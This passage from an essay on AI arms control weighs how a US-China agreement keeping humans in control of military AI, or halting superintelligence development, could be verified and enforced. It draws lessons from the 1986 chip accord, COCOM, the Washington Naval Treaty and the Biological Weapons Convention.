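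Other parts of the U.S.-China relationship have the same problem. By late May, China had not confirmed the $17 billion a year in farm purchases that the White House announced after that month's summit, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. In its account of the talks, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding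 would work.

Even Bessent's version can be read in more than one way. In an interview quoted by Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording might require a person to approve every shot by an automated air-defense gun, while the second would let a general approve an operation and leave the rest to the machines. China could follow the second wording for years while American officials accused it of violating the first.

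The comparison with 1986 makes this look worse. The side letter was secret and evasive, but it was signed and gave a number and a date, and the two governments still disagreed about whether it was a promise. American negotiators had also relied on MITI's spoken assurances, and had nothing in writing to cite for those when the foreign share failed to rise. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, which the White House put in writing. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* quotes the White House statement as affirming "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

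Writing either promise down would not make it verifiable. An inspector could see that an officer has to press a button, but not whether the officer has the time and information to disagree with the machine's output. An unwritten understanding cannot support an accusation of cheating, let alone a penalty, but it can still be worth having because officers on both sides can appeal to it and diplomats can use it as a starting point.

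### Enforcement against a rival

The United States could punish Japan in 1987 at little risk. Japan sold far more to America than it bought, depended on American forces for its defense, and had no good way to retaliate. Andrade's essay uses a helpful test of such leverage from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying pressure should need the trade less than its target does, the target should be unable to get the same goods elsewhere, and the demand should be small enough for the target to accept.

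Japan came close to meeting these conditions, at least for the promise on prices. It needed the American market and could not easily replace it, and the United States was asking it to make its chip makers charge more, which was profitable for them. China meets the conditions much less well. It controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, by Andrade's figure, and restricted exports of them in 2025. It also treats self-sufficiency in advanced technology as a national goal, so it might see a limit on its best AI systems as a threat to its security.

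Access to American chips gives Washington less leverage than one might expect. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under license, because it was trying to develop its own. He also thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, China is already accepting worse chips to become independent, and a threat to withhold the H200 would put little pressure on it.

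COCOM, the Cold War export-control group whose licensing rules MITI used to check chip prices, is a closer case of economic pressure on a rival. It lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of its lessons for export controls on China, describes COCOM as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty. The Soviet Union, its target, had promised nothing, so COCOM is evidence about keeping technology from a rival but not about making a rival keep an agreement.

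COCOM's results were mixed. The Soviet Union got around the controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments via other countries. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new, much quieter propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines in violation of COCOM's rules. That year's American tariffs were also aimed at Toshiba, among other chip makers, so the United States was in dispute with the company over two sets of export rules at once.

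Still, COCOM probably delayed Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain had an interest in saying so, and shortly afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Western lead to the Soviet economy, which made poor use even of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at adopting and improving what they get.

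COCOM also strained American alliances. Its lists of banned goods grew, allied companies lost sales, and Washington responded to weak enforcement by applying its own rules to foreign firms. The draft treaty would rely on similar tools, including export controls, sanctions and visa bans, against countries that stayed outside it. If those failed, its members would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence. Disrupting a nuclear power's development could be more dangerous than the violation.

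If one of the two leading powers violated the agreement, the most credible penalty would probably be to end it. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could resume its own training, and China could do the same if the United States cheated. Neither country would need the other's permission or a favorable trade balance. But this threat deters cheating only if the other side finds out before the cheater has gained a decisive lead.

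A fast response to violations therefore matters more for AI than it did for chips. The United States took five months to answer the SIA's complaint with tariffs. METR estimates that AI progress is roughly twice as fast as it was, so an AI company could now make as much progress in five months as it used to make in ten. A secret project with fewer chips would move more slowly, but it could still gain ground because the agreement would have stopped everyone else.

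### The arguments over signing anything

*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, favors talking to China but warns against any binding limit. It uses two treaties to show how limits can harm the countries that obey them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the tonnage of battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began to build freely, after the other signatories had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programs in history, which the countries that complied did not foresee.

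R Street thinks AI would be worse on both counts. It argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. It also argues that an outsider cannot tell a lawful research program from a forbidden one.

The argument about research is the stronger of the two. Inspectors can count chips and re-run training, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads. The draft treaty's research ban would depend almost entirely on interviews and whistleblowers, and nobody knows how well those would work. Some of the banned research would also be hard to define without telling everyone what to look for.

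R Street overlooks compute, which is a fair equivalent to tonnage. Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's power, as tonnage was of a battleship's. The naval treaty is also an odd example of a verification problem, since Japan left openly and everyone could see the ships. It does show that a party can prepare to leave, which is a reason to require long notice of withdrawal and to keep enough capacity to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention fits R Street's case better, but it had no inspectors, so it is a good argument against signing a similar agreement and a weaker one against an agreement with real checks.

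Scher and colleagues argue that having no agreement is dangerous. They cite surveys in which many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Each country therefore has a reason to keep going even if both would prefer to stop, and only an agreement that each could verify would change that. They also argue that delay makes verification harder, because chips are spreading and the supply chain may become less concentrated.

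They acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI systems, ending the American lead, hurting the industry and financial markets, risking leaks through inspections, and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. Whether the treaty is justified despite these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which no verification method can determine.

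The two positions agree more on the first steps than on the final goal. R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms, while Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their treaty. An early stage could require each government to tell the other about its largest training runs and let a few inspectors visit the declared sites. If one side cheated, the other would have lost little, since it would not yet have halted any of its own AI work, and both would have learned how good their inspectors were. R Street would answer that the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.
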